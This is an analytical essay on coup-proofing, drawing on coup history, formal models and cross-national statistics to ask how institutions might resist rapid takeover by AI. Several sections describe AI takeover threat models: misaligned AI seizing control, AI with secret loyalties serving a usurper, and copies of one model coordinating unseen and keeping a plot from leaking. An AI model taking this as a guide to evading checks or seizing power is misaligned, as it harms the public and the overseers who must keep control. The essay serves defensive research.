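# Coup-proofing and what it suggests for protecting institutions against rapid takeover by AI systems

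## What coup-proofing is and why a small group can seize power quickly

Coup-proofing is the set of measures a regime takes to prevent a coup or to make one fail. A coup is an illegal attempt by the military or other insiders of the state to seize executive power. Rulers who fear one divide their armed forces among rival organizations, give the most sensitive commands to relatives, set security agencies to watch one another, and move officers between posts before they can gather a following. These measures usually make the military less effective, because troops who can't easily combine against the ruler also struggle to combine against a foreign army. Researchers who worry about AI have recently become interested in coup-proofing because it offers a long record of attempts to stop a small group inside a state from seizing full control. AI could allow even smaller groups to do this, or AI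 systems could do it themselves.

A coup is the work of insiders, unlike a revolution, which usually starts with larger and less organized crowds. Political scientists call it a self-coup when a ruler who came to office legally breaks the law to stay in office or escape its limits.

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's widely used dataset lists 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. More recently, soldiers took power eleven times in Africa between 2020 and the end of 2025. Another attempt failed in Benin in December 2025. Benin had kept its army under civilian control while juntas took power in neighboring countries (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap*, 2026).

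### How a few soldiers displace a government

The best-known account of how a coup works comes from the strategist Edward Luttwak, whose handbook *Coup d'État* was first published at the end of the 1960s. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999), a study of how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves, summarizes his account. The plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state, such as the brigade nearest the capital, then use that part to cut the government off from everything else it controls. If all goes well, they never fight the rest of the state, but they need the remaining officials and the population to accept them quickly.

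Speed matters because for some hours nobody outside the plot knows who is winning. An officer who resists a successful coup may be executed, and so may one who joins a failed coup, so most officers wait to see what the others do. If the plotters already hold the palace, this waiting helps them. In the revised edition of the handbook, Luttwak calls the coup a form of politics that needs "guns as an aid to persuasion", which seems right to emphasize persuasion. He adds that plotters now gain little from seizing the radio station, because even very small countries may have a dozen of them. Plotters who have secured wide enough agreement beforehand may not need to move troops visibly. They can simply announce that they have taken power, according to the quotation that opens The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of a book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin.

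Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, takes three figures for very small coups from De Bruin's book: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 in Ghana in 1981. The paper dates the Gabonese coup to 1963 and calls it a success, but it took place in February 1964 and the plotters held power for about two days. Marshall's *Conflict Trends in Africa*, a dated list of African coups, gives it the same code as a failed attempt in Ghana in 1967.

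On the night of 17 February, some 150 soldiers, gendarmes and police seized the presidential palace in Libreville under the pretext of an exercise. They dragged President Léon M'ba from bed at gunpoint, then arrested the president of the National Assembly, who had come to the gate to ask what was going on, and almost the whole cabinet. They shut the airport, took the post office and the radio station, and broadcast a statement every half hour. They also made M'ba concede defeat on the radio. Nobody fired a shot during the takeover. The senior officers stayed at home. The public hardly reacted, and the plotters took this for approval.

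The plotters had not planned for France, which had signed a defense treaty with Gabon in 1960. They had also failed to arrest the vice-president, who could sign a letter approving French intervention. French paratroopers toppled the new government on the night of 19 February and put M'ba back in office. So 150 people could take a capital in one night, but they could not hold it once a force beyond their control intervened.

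The raw numbers also understate how large some of these groups were relative to their countries' armies. Gabon's whole army had about 600 men, and Dahomey's had about 800 a few years before its 1967 coup. The figure of ten soldiers in Ghana is harder to explain this way, since Ghana's army was many times larger. But in all three countries, the figure includes only the people who acted, not those who could have intervened and did not. A coup depends at least as much on the people who hold back. Davidson and colleagues list some of their reasons: fear of bloodshed, intimidation, political pressure, the plotters' real or apparent popularity, confusion that lasts until it is too late, and inertia.

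Other institutions sometimes resist a coup. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson says that anyone who declares a military coup runs the risk that other organs of government and important businesses will refuse to go along. His example is a coup in Ghana that met with discontent across many parts of society.

### The measures and what they are meant to stop

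If a coup is the capture of a state by a small group within it, then coup-proofing, as Quinlivan puts it, consists in building structures that leave small groups few chances to use the state in this way. The Saudi, Iraqi and Syrian regimes had five elements in common:

1. Special loyalties: the ruler fills the posts that a coup would need with people bound to the regime by family, ethnicity or religion, so that plotters cannot recruit there.
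2. Parallel forces: a second armed force stands beside the regular army, to stop disloyal troops from reaching the palace unopposed.
3. Overlapping security agencies: several agencies watch the army and one another, each with its own line to the leadership, so that no plot can ripen unnoticed and no single agency can hide one.
4. Technical expertness: the regime encourages professional skill in the regular military, to keep officers from looking to politics for a career.
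5. Money: the regime pays for all of this generously enough that the guards do not become a source of discontent themselves.

Expertness fits poorly in this list because promoting officers for their skill can conflict with promoting them for who their relatives are. Quinlivan also concludes that coup-proofing reduces a state's military power. The regimes handled the tension between skill and loyalty by applying strict loyalty tests to the posts that mattered for a coup and looser ones elsewhere.

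A ruler can't apply the strict tests everywhere because the trusted group can be too small to supply enough guards. If the group makes up a share *g* of the population, and men of military age make up a share *m* of the group, it can supply at most 1,000 × *g* × *m* guards per 1,000 inhabitants. For the Alawites, the religious minority to which Syria's ruler belonged, Quinlivan puts *g* at 12 percent and *m* (men aged 20 to 39) at 11.4 percent, which gives 13.7 guards per 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000, but a government that has to keep order by force may need as many as 20, as in Northern Ireland. So the Alawites could police Syria in quiet times, but would fall short in a serious internal conflict even if every young man among them served. Saddam Hussein's own tribe made up about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population, so the same formula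 gives roughly one guard for every 7,000 inhabitants.

Armies need even more people. A group must number more than 70,000 and enlist all of its men in that age range to supply 10,000 ordinary soldiers for one division. A trusted minority that can protect a palace is therefore too small to fill an army fit for foreign war. The ruler has to arm people from outside the group and then needs a way to stop them from seizing power.

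A counterweight is a force or institution placed to resist another's attempt to seize power. French paratroopers served as one in Gabon, though they answered to Paris. Counterbalancing is the policy of dividing armed force among organizations that answer separately to the ruler, so that one can resist another.

According to Quinlivan, a counterweight must be large enough, loyal enough and near enough to engage disloyal units around the few places that matter. It does not have to match the army in size or be able to win a civil war. It should carry the same kind of weapons as regular units, so that plotters have to take it into account, and it should report to the ruler without going through the defense ministry. Its soldiers must also believe that they can face the army. Such a force can be enough because plotters count on being accepted quickly, and they lose that once they have to fight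 for the capital, even if they might eventually win the battle.

Officer rotation and duplicated command belong with Quinlivan's five measures. Officer rotation regularly transfers commanders between posts to stop any of them from building a personal following among the troops. Duplicated command passes orders or reports between the top and the units through two or more separate channels, to keep any one commander from moving troops or concealing their movements alone. The counterweight's separate channel to the ruler is one example.

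Quinlivan treats the survival of the three regimes as the essential demonstration that coup-proofing works, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Quinlivan picked regimes that had lasted. The change in Syria is still striking. The country had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, and Hafez al-Asad, who won the last of them, was still in power when Quinlivan wrote in 1999. But Quinlivan also reports other reasons why coups had become less common in the leading Arab states by 1980, such as the prestige that officers lost through military defeat.

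Coup-proofing protects whoever is already in power, so it offers no defense against a self-coup. A well-armed guard loyal to one person might make a self-coup easier.

### AI acting alone, and people acting through AI

All of these measures are based on the assumption that plotters must recruit people to seize power, and that those people may refuse. AI could undermine this assumption in two ways.

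In one kind of AI takeover, a few people use AI systems to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup has always needed. Davidson and colleagues observe that even dictators rely on other people today. If AI systems that obey a single leader do the work instead, nobody is left who can refuse. These systems might obey openly, or they might have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition, instilled by training, to serve a particular person or group. In the other kind, AI systems seize control against everyone's wishes, including those of the people who built and deployed them. Researchers call systems with such unintended aims misaligned.

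The two threats can occur together. Davidson and colleagues think a coup staged with AI systems that only appear obedient could succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves. Distinguishing the threats still matters because a protection against one can make the other worse. If engineers could make military AI perfectly obedient to the head of state, there would be no danger of it acting on its own, but the head of state would have an army that never refuses an illegal order. Courts or colleagues can try to keep a human usurper from gaining sole control of the necessary systems, but a safeguard against a misaligned system has to limit what the system itself can do, whoever is supposed to be in charge.

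The AI systems in question are mostly AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by acting on other systems, such as a company's files, network or payment software. As of late 2026, agents write, test and run software with little supervision, and they can divide a large job among many copies working at once. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues described the AI that concerned them as far beyond any that then existed. AI systems have since come closer to that description, particularly in programming and in breaking into computer networks.

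### What different kinds of evidence can answer

No AI system has overthrown a government, so nobody can directly observe which institutions would withstand an AI takeover. The evidence has to come from human coups and from machinery built on similar principles.

Formal models of human coups can show whether a counterweight gives soldiers a reason to resist, provided that the soldiers want what the model assumes they want. Cross-country statistics can test separately whether counterbalancing makes coup attempts rarer and whether it makes them more likely to fail. De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) finds that counterbalancing helps to defeat attempts but is not associated with fewer of them. Such statistics do little to explain why a particular guard fought or stood aside, which requires case histories. Personnel records can reveal whether rulers really rotate the officers they distrust,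 and battlefield comparisons help to estimate how much coup-proofing weakens an army in war.

The technical evidence covers narrower questions, but its measurements are often better. Operating records show how well barriers hold up in daily use, including the locks on nuclear weapons and two-person rules, which forbid anyone to carry out a critical action alone. Experiments can test whether separately built programs make the same mistakes. Large outages and intrusions show how far one fault can spread through shared software, and government contracts indicate how many independent suppliers of AI a state has. The number of suppliers matters for counterweights because, if the palace guard and the army both depend on copies of one AI model, a single flaw or hidden instruction could reach both. The history of human guards would then be a poor guide to whether one force would resist the other.

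## Formal models of how divided forces deter or provoke a coup

A counterweight can stop a coup without fighting if the officers who might join the plot expect it to resist. Political scientists and economists have used formal models to work out when officers would expect this. These models assign each actor a gain or loss for every outcome, then derive what each would do given what the others are likely to do. The models disagree on whether dividing the armed forces makes a ruler safer. The answer depends largely on what the officers know and whether they can act before the ruler has finished weakening them.

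### Units join the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which everyone wants to do what the others are doing and so must guess what they will choose. He contrasts this with a battle, which the stronger side wins, and an election, which the more popular side wins. Singh compared coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and drew on hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana, according to Good Authority's review of the book, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Most of the officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took, according to a review in War on the Rocks. They said they chose the likely winner out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. Officers might say this afterwards whatever their motives had been,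 but many of them do wait before taking a side, which fits their account.

Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact". Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. A broadcast from the main radio station helps because each officer hears it and knows that the others hear it too. This may be why Luttwak thinks radio stations have lost their value to plotters, since no officer can now be sure what the others are listening to.

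Suppose a unit gains 2 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 8 by joining one that fails, and gets 0 by staying loyal. If it believes the coup will succeed with probability *p*, its expected payoff from joining is 2*p* − 8(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 8/(2 + 8), or 80 percent.

A palace guard can deter a commander from joining a coup even if the guard will probably stand aside. Suppose the commander will join only if the coup has more than an 80 percent chance of success, and puts that chance at 90 percent if the guard stands aside and 50 percent if it fights. The commander will then join only if he thinks the guard is less than 25 percent likely to fight. Other commanders make the same calculation, and each has more reason to hesitate because he can guess that the others are hesitating too.

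The guard's commander faces this choice too, and may join a coup that looks likely to succeed. Rulers try to prevent this by reducing what the guard would gain from joining. If the guard would gain nothing even from a successful coup, it has no reason to join, however likely the coup is to succeed. Quinlivan notes that members of Iraq's security services had taken part in so many of the regime's crimes that they could not simply switch sides.

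The example also assumes that loyal units lose nothing if the coup wins, which is often false. If the winners punish loyal units with a loss of 3, the threshold falls from 80 percent to 8/13, or about 62 percent. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that the prospect of a purge makes undecided officers join early instead of waiting. A reputation for savagery therefore helps plotters, but only up to a point, because few people want to join a junta that might purge them next.

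The reasoning so far doesn't determine whether the units join a coup, because they all join if they expect the others to, and none join if they expect nobody to. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, resolve this with a global game, a coordination game in which each player has a slightly different private impression of how strong the regime is. The regime's strength is the share of potential participants needed to overthrow it. If the private impressions are almost accurate, the coup succeeds only when this share is at most benefit/(benefit + cost), which is 20 percent for a benefit of 2 and a cost of 8.

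The 20 percent threshold follows from the 80 percent chance of success that a unit needs before it will join. A unit that is indifferent between joining and staying out can't tell whether the others are more or less optimistic than it is, so it treats every level of participation as equally likely. If the regime falls once 20 percent join, the coup then has an 80 percent chance of success. A guard that raised the necessary share from 10 to 30 percent would therefore stop every unit from joining a coup that all of them would otherwise have joined. Real officers are unlikely to be this precise. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments give global games only limited support, and that people often behave as though they think just a few steps ahead.

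### A larger plot is easier to discover

A counterweight also forces plotters to recruit more people. Quinlivan argues that involving more units requires more conspirators and more messages between them, which raises the chance that somebody exposes the plot. If each conspirator has a 5 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among *n* people is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 23 percent for 5 people and 64 percent for 20.

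The formula assumes that each person leaks or keeps quiet independently of the others. Plotters often recruit relatives and old comrades, who may all keep quiet together, so the risk of exposure grows more slowly as the plot expands. A security agency with informers in every unit can raise the risk per person above 5 percent. At 10 percent per person, the chance of exposure is 41 percent with 5 people and 88 percent with 20, so informers and counterweights reinforce each other.

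This also explains why Quinlivan counts professional skill as a protection against coups. A less careful officer might attempt a coup with a few men. A well-trained officer assumes that the plotters may have to defeat the parallel force, and so wants several times its combat power. That officer then writes detailed plans and coordinates them with other units, which gives the security agencies more to find.

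### The guardianship dilemma

Any force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove that ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. It applies to the forces that counterbalance the army as well as to the army itself, since a guard that can hold the palace against other troops can also keep the ruler out.

In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, the political scientist Milan Svolik (2012) describes the problem as moral hazard, because paying soldiers to deal with a danger also gives them the means to exploit the ruler. He distinguishes three outcomes. Rulers who hardly need the army for repression, or who accept some risk of revolt, can keep it under full political control. Tunisia's presidents did this by keeping the army small and out of politics, but in the uprising that began in 2010, protesters overwhelmed the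 police and the army chief refused to help. Rulers who face very large mass threats have to give the army whatever it asks for. Between these extremes, the ruler and the army bargain by threatening each other, and a coup happens when one of them pushes too far.

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) argues that the usual version of the dilemma overlooks that a general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies. In the paper's model, a ruler gives a general an army of strength *s*. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup against the ruler's own guard, which has strength 1. Whoever is left in charge then faces an outside threat of strength *T*, which may be a foreign army or a rebellion. A force of strength *s* beats an opponent of strength *t* with probability *s*/(*s* + *t*). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, his present privileges are worth *b*, attempting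 a coup lowers his payoff by *c*, and defeat leaves him with nothing.

- Loyalty pays *b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*).
- A coup pays *s*/(*s* + 1) × *s*/(*s* + *T*) − *c*.

McMahon and Slantchev illustrate the model with *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.3. With these values, if an army of strength 4 faces an outside threat of equal strength, the general's payoff is 0.125 from loyalty and 0.10 from a coup, so he stays loyal. If the threat has strength 1, his payoff is 0.20 from loyalty and 0.34 from a coup, so he rebels. The stronger threat keeps him loyal because he would probably not hold power for long after a coup.

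When both the ruler and the general know the size of the threat, the ruler can choose an army that will stay loyal, and no coup occurs. Against the smaller threat, the ruler must limit the army's strength to about 2.2, although he would prefer 3. The dilemma returns if only the general knows the size of the threat. A ruler who prepares for the larger threat with an army of 4 will face a coup if the threat turns out to be small. An army of 2.2 is loyal either way, but it has only a 35 percent chance of beating the larger threat, compared with 50 percent for an army of 4.

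Coup-proofing helps in this model by making a coup more costly. If *c* rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the army can reach a strength of about 3.3 before it becomes disloyal under the smaller threat, and the ruler wants less strength than that. Quinlivan similarly thinks that parallel forces allow rulers to keep larger regular armies. But the model leaves out any harm coup-proofing does to the army's ability to fight.

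The argument also requires that the enemy threaten the general as much as the ruler. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can also be disloyal by standing aside while outsiders overthrow the ruler, as Tunisia's did. Competent armies often survive a change of regime, so they have less reason to save the old one. Paine concludes that only radical movements that threaten the whole elite make a competent army loyal. Mali's 2012 coup is also a problem for McMahon and Slantchev's argument. They cite it to show that threats outlast governments, since the new rulers still had to deal with the Tuareg rebellion, but the rebellion evidently had not deterred the soldiers from staging the coup.

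If a strong army is dangerous, a ruler might prefer a less capable commander. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a dictator who chooses a chief subordinate. A more competent subordinate is better at judging which plotters are likely to win, and therefore when to change sides. Weak rulers therefore choose mediocre but loyal subordinates. They can't easily secure a competent subordinate's loyalty with threats, because a dictator can punish a traitor only after surviving the betrayal. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression makes losing office more dangerous for the ruler, who then puts even more weight on loyalty.

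McMahon and Slantchev reject the trade-off between loyalty and competence. In their model, competence and resources both strengthen the army, but only resources cost money. A ruler who wants a weaker army should therefore hire the most competent general available and give him fewer resources. This seems right if a general's skill matters only in battle, but Egorov and Sonin are concerned with skill at judging who will win, which a smaller budget does not remove.

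### Why a ruler in danger may leave the army alone

The models so far assume that the ruler's precautions are already in place. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, examines the period when the ruler is still introducing them. Officers can usually see a purge coming, and it takes time to have its full effect, so they can strike before they lose their power. In 1971 Uganda's president, Milton Obote, tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and lost office within hours.

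In Sudduth's model, officers compare their chance of a successful coup now with their chance after a purge has taken effect. If they have a 20 percent chance today and would have a 50 percent chance next year without a purge, they will tolerate one that lowers next year's chance to 20 percent, because waiting leaves them no worse off. If their chance is 50 percent today and would be the same next year without a purge, any purge gives them a reason to act at once. The ruler should therefore purge only when the officers are temporarily weak. The same reasoning should apply to creating a new palace guard, which takes time to recruit and arm.

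This reverses the common view, which Sudduth sets out in a review, *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (2016), that rulers coup-proof most when they feel most at risk. Sudduth's statistical work, including *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival* (2017), supports the opposite view. Baker and colleagues, however, find more coup-proofing in weaker regimes and suggest that it may be a symptom of weakness. Both findings could be true if weak rulers want protection for years but introduce it only when the risk of a coup is temporarily low. A more basic objection is that Sudduth's model treats the officers as a single player. If Singh is right that acting together is the hardest thing officers have to do, a ruler might get away with a purge at a dangerous time because each officer waits for another to move first.

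### Predictions that data could test

The theories differ on when coups are most likely. In the traditional guardianship dilemma, coups become more likely as threats grow and rulers build up their armies. McMahon and Slantchev expect the most coups in long periods of peace, when rulers and generals can easily disagree about hypothetical dangers. They expect fewer in international crises and the fewest in long wars. In *Contracting on Violence*, Svolik (2013) expects military intervention to peak at intermediate levels of mass threat, and reports supporting data. Records of wars, crises and uprisings could help decide between these theories, though nobody can directly measure how far a ruler and a general disagree.

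The effect of counterweights is harder to test because plotters choose when to act. Capozza argues that they wait until the odds justify the risk, which would explain why about half of coups succeed even as attempts become rarer. If plotters can see a counterweight and judge it correctly, it should reduce the number of attempts without changing the success rate much. De Bruin finds the opposite, that coups fail more often but attempts are not clearly rarer. Perhaps plotters misjudge whether the counterweight will fight. Sudduth makes a clearer prediction, that rulers who took power in a coup will purge most in their first years, when few officers would join a plot against them.

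### Assumptions that may not hold for AI systems

These models all describe people, so they apply to AI systems only where the systems share the motives the models assume. Fear is the most doubtful of these motives. The threshold of 80 percent depends on a loss of 8, which for an officer may mean prison or death. An AI system would face a comparable loss only if it were trying to keep something, such as its present goals or its continued operation. A system that had nothing to lose and wanted anything from a takeover would join at any odds of success above zero. A rival system might still defeat it, but the prospect of a fight would not deter it.

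Rewards may also work differently for AI systems. McMahon and Slantchev assume that every general would like to rule, and that privileges make him more content to serve. Privileges would be unnecessary for a system that reliably obeyed its operator, and might not influence one with a secret loyalty. In either case the ruler would have to rely on the system's training, which is harder to inspect than a general's salary.

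Mutual suspicion matters most for counterweights. In the coordination model, officers hesitate because each has a different impression of the regime and can't be sure what the others will do. Two copies of one AI model that receive the same information may reach the same conclusion, and each may be able to predict the other's decision without communicating. The leak formula would also fail, since twenty copies that always decide alike are no more likely to expose a plot than one. Human plotters could also benefit from replacing conspirators with AI systems that never report anything. Replacing 15 of 20 would reduce the chance of exposure in the earlier example from 64 to 23 percent. Systems trained to report requests to join a plot could have the opposite effect.

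McMahon and Slantchev's point about information, by contrast, does not depend on human motives. A government that used an AI system to assess threats might know less about them than the system, and would rely on the system's assessments when deciding how much power to give it.

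## Cross-national statistics on coup attempts and their outcomes

Counterweights might deter plotters from attempting a coup or only make their attempts fail, and theory does not settle which. Researchers test for deterrence by comparing the years in which a country had a coup attempt with the years in which it had none, and they test whether counterweights defeat coups by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. Erica De Bruin found that counterweights defeat coups without making attempts rarer. Her finding rests on the most detailed data, but researchers who measure the division of the armed forces in other ways have reached different results, including the reverse.

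### How to count a counterweight

Many older studies took their figures from *The Military Balance*, a survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement* (Jin 2024) reports that scholars have questioned how consistent those figures are across countries. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin 2021) introduces a replacement, the State Security Forces dataset, which details the supervision, staffing, equipment and deployment of 375 forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. De Bruin drew on more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs by coup participants, media reports and other sources (*6+1 Questions*, De Bruin 2021).

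In the version of the data that Jin uses, a unit counts as a counterweight if it is based within 60 miles of the capital and is outside the regular military chain of command. The distance limit excludes forces such as a border guard on a distant frontier, which may answer to the interior ministry but couldn't reach the palace in time to stop a coup. The second condition excludes units in the capital that take orders from the army's commanders, because those commanders might be the plotters.

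Unlike Quinlivan and many others who had studied counterbalancing, De Bruin also included rulers who fell.

### Attempts fail more often but do not become rarer

De Bruin writes in Good Authority's *Trump wants Venezuela's military to remove its president* (2019) that coup attempts fail almost twice as often against regimes with at least three security forces as against regimes with fewer. About half of all attempts fail, so if both kinds of regime had faced equal numbers of attempts, the failure rates would be about two thirds for regimes with at least three forces and one third for the rest.

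Regimes with many security forces also differ from others in other ways, so counterweights may not account for the whole gap in coup success. De Bruin checked one rival explanation, the strength of the army. According to The Strategy Bridge, she found that army strength correlated only weakly with both coup success and counterbalancing, so it probably doesn't explain her result.

In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin finds that creating a new security force as a counterweight to the military raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. Officers dislike competing with the new force for money and recruits, and they may prefer to act before it is ready.

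Suppose a ruler faces a 5 percent chance of a coup attempt each year, and two thirds of attempts succeed. The ruler's yearly risk of losing power to a coup is then 3.3 percent. If a new guard doubled the odds of an attempt in its first year, the chance of an attempt that year would rise to about 9.5 percent. If the guard also halved the chance of success, to one third, the ruler's risk that year would be 3.2 percent, almost the same as before. From the second year, with the chance of an attempt back at 5 percent, the risk would be 1.7 percent. So a counterweight could be worth its initial danger if the guard can fight soon after the ruler creates it. If it can't, the risk in the first year would nearly double.

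A ruler who survives a coup attempt may still face a longer conflict. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom turn into civil wars, but that an armed counterweight makes that escalation more likely. This is unsurprising, since a counterweight defeats a coup by being willing to fight it.

### Why some soldiers resist

Counterweights might defeat coups by making it harder for plotters to coordinate, because the commanders of separate forces rarely meet and can't easily sound one another out. Or they might do so by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. Members of a counterweight can expect the new rulers to disband their force or put it under the army, so even those who don't care for the old ruler have something to lose.

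De Bruin traced sixteen coup attempts, twelve failed and four successful, and found much more evidence of resistance than of blocked coordination. This matters for AI because a government can put AI systems under separate commands much more easily than it can give them a reason to resist each other.

However, the method is biased toward this answer. All sixteen plots went ahead, so their members had already coordinated well enough to act. A plot that collapsed because its members couldn't recruit in the palace guard would not be in the sample.

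De Bruin finds that counterweights don't make coup attempts rarer. She could argue from this that they don't often stop plots before they become attempts, but counterweights may also create more plots by angering officers. If ten plots formed without a counterweight and half went ahead, there would be five attempts. If a counterweight raised the number of plots to fifteen but stopped two thirds of them, there would still be five. Nobody has a complete record of abandoned plots, so researchers can't tell these cases apart by counting attempts.

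### Which new forces precede coup attempts

De Bruin also finds that new popular militias and new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, but she finds no statistically significant relationship between that risk and new presidential guards or new militarized police.

One possible reason is that a militia arms large numbers of civilians and challenges the army's position as the country's main armed force, while an intelligence service threatens officers personally. A ruler can present militarized police as a response to crime, and a guard may be too small to take much money from the army. Guards and police could still have a real effect despite the lack of a significant result, because coup attempts and new guards are both rare enough that the data could miss it.

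The case histories give clearer support for militarized police than for presidential guards. Of the four countries De Bruin compares, Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police, and their rulers survived. Ghana created a presidential guard and Mali a militia, and both rulers fell.

### Guards and the capture of the ruler

A presidential guard may matter most in the first hours, when plotters try to seize the ruler. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) examines this with data on 387 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017, of which 193 succeeded. An attempt counts as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1964 attempt in Gabon counts as a failure even though the plotters caught the president. A ruler counts as captured if the plotters detained him at any point, even if he later escaped, but not if they only surrounded him.

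Matthews uses logistic regression to estimate how one factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding others constant, including whether a general led the plot, the size of the army, its spending per soldier, national income and the time since the last coup. With these factors at typical values, plotters who captured the ruler had about an 84 percent chance of success, compared with 25 percent for those who did not. Plotters had a 56 percent chance of capturing a ruler without a presidential guard and a 28 percent chance of capturing one with a guard. When generals led the plot, a guard lowered the chance of capture from 69 to 39 percent.

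Together, these estimates suggest that a guard reduces a coup's chance of success from about 58 to 42 percent. This assumes that capturing the ruler causes success, and that a guard helps only by preventing capture. The first assumption is doubtful because plotters can arrest the ruler after they have won, so some captures may result from success.

Matthews also excludes coups that the presidential guard helped plan. This is reasonable for measuring how well a loyal guard protects a ruler. But a ruler deciding whether to create a guard also needs to know how often guards rebel, which the estimate leaves out.

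Matthews finds that the total number of counterweights had no significant effect on whether coups succeeded, which seems to contradict De Bruin. However, the analysis also controls for whether the plotters captured the ruler. If guards defeat coups by keeping the ruler free, controlling for capture hides much of their effect. Matthews finds that a dedicated guard protects the ruler from capture, but does not find that adding more forces does. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, the president of Bangladesh, had a militia of 30,000 in 1975 but no presidential guard, and soldiers killed him in his home.

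### Other measures give other answers

Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, studied coups worldwide from 1961 to 2000. According to Sudduth's review, coup attempts were rarer and less likely to succeed in countries whose paramilitary forces were large relative to the regular army. Dividing the military into more organizations, however, had no effect on how often coups were attempted or how likely they were to succeed.

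The usual measure of such division is the effective number of forces, which gives large forces more weight than small ones. If each force has a share *s* of all the soldiers, the effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. An army and a guard of equal size give an effective number of 2. If the army has 90 percent of the soldiers and the guard has 10 percent, the effective number is 1/(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.2, which is close to the value of 1 for an army alone. Quinlivan argued that a counterweight can be much smaller than the army if it is near the palace. The effective number barely changes when a ruler creates a small palace guard, so it could miss most of the guard's effect.

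Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, found a U-shaped relationship between how divided a country's armed forces were and its risk of a coup attempt from 1975 to 1999. The risk fell as division increased to about two equally strong military organizations, then rose with further division. They attribute this partly to polarization, which is greatest when two equal blocs face each other. The U-shape could explain why some studies find no effect, because the falling and rising halves of the curve may nearly cancel out in a test for a steady rise or fall.

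But Böhmelt and Pilster found no such relationship for whether attempts succeed. De Bruin reports the opposite, an effect on outcomes but not on attempts. Böhmelt and Pilster's data cover a shorter period, and their measure depends more on the relative size of forces. De Bruin's measure takes account of where the forces are and who commands them, which seems closer to what a counterweight needs to stop a coup.

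Jin combines sixteen indicators into a single score for 76 countries from 1965 to 2005. The indicators include different kinds of security force, civilians in cabinet posts, purges of officers and cuts in military spending. The method comes from educational testing, where a correct answer to a hard question reveals more about a strong student than one to an easy question. A counterweight near the capital is like a hard question because it usually appears only in regimes with high overall scores.

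The scores run from about −1.8 to 1.9. A one-point increase is associated with 35 percent lower odds of a coup attempt in a given year, or 44 percent lower odds when Jin compares each country only with itself at other times. In the comparison across countries, the odds of a successful coup fall by almost the same proportion as the odds of an attempt. This suggests that coup-proofing makes coup attempts rarer but no more likely to fail, which is again the opposite of De Bruin's result. When Jin controls for democracy and national income, only the effect on attempts remains statistically significant.

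The link between higher scores on Jin's coup-proofing measure and fewer coups is weak evidence that coup-proofing deters coups. Jin uses this link to show that the score measures coup-proofing correctly, so it can't also serve as an independent test of whether coup-proofing works. Military regimes also receive the lowest scores, partly because officers hold cabinet posts in them, and they may have more coups for reasons unrelated to counterweights.

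Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book, wanted it to compare the old and new measures of counterbalancing directly. That would help show how much of the disagreement between studies comes from the measures and how much from the countries and years covered. His own research has made him doubt that counterbalancing prevents coups, which he considers consistent with De Bruin's findings.

### Fewer coups in the Middle East

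In *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, Albrecht (2015) questions the success that Quinlivan attributes to Middle Eastern regimes. In data from the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, the number of coups declined, but the risk that a ruler would fall to a coup during his time in office stayed constant.

These findings are compatible because rulers stayed in office longer. If a third of rulers eventually fall to a coup and each lasts 4 years, a country has a successful coup about every 12 years. If each lasts 20 years, it has one about every 60 years, though each ruler's chance of falling to a coup is still one in three.

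Albrecht accepts that sophisticated coup-proofing gives rulers more time in office and stops one coup from leading to another. That seems close to what rulers want from it, so the word "myth" in his paper's title may be too strong. But his results suggest that coup-proofing leaves officers willing to stage a coup when they see an opportunity. Plotters tend to act just after a change of ruler, or when a ruler has been in office so long that he is a lame duck. They are more likely to succeed if the central military leadership supports them.

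### Rulers choose when to build counterweights

The effects of counterweights are hard to measure because rulers don't create them at random. Suppose a counterweight halves the annual risk of a coup attempt, but only rulers who face a 12 percent risk create one. Their risk falls to 6 percent. If the other rulers already faced a 6 percent risk, both groups would have the same rate of attempts, and the counterweights would appear useless. The Strategy Bridge reports that De Bruin can't rule out a similar explanation for the attempts that follow a new force, since rulers in danger may be more likely both to create a force and to face a coup.

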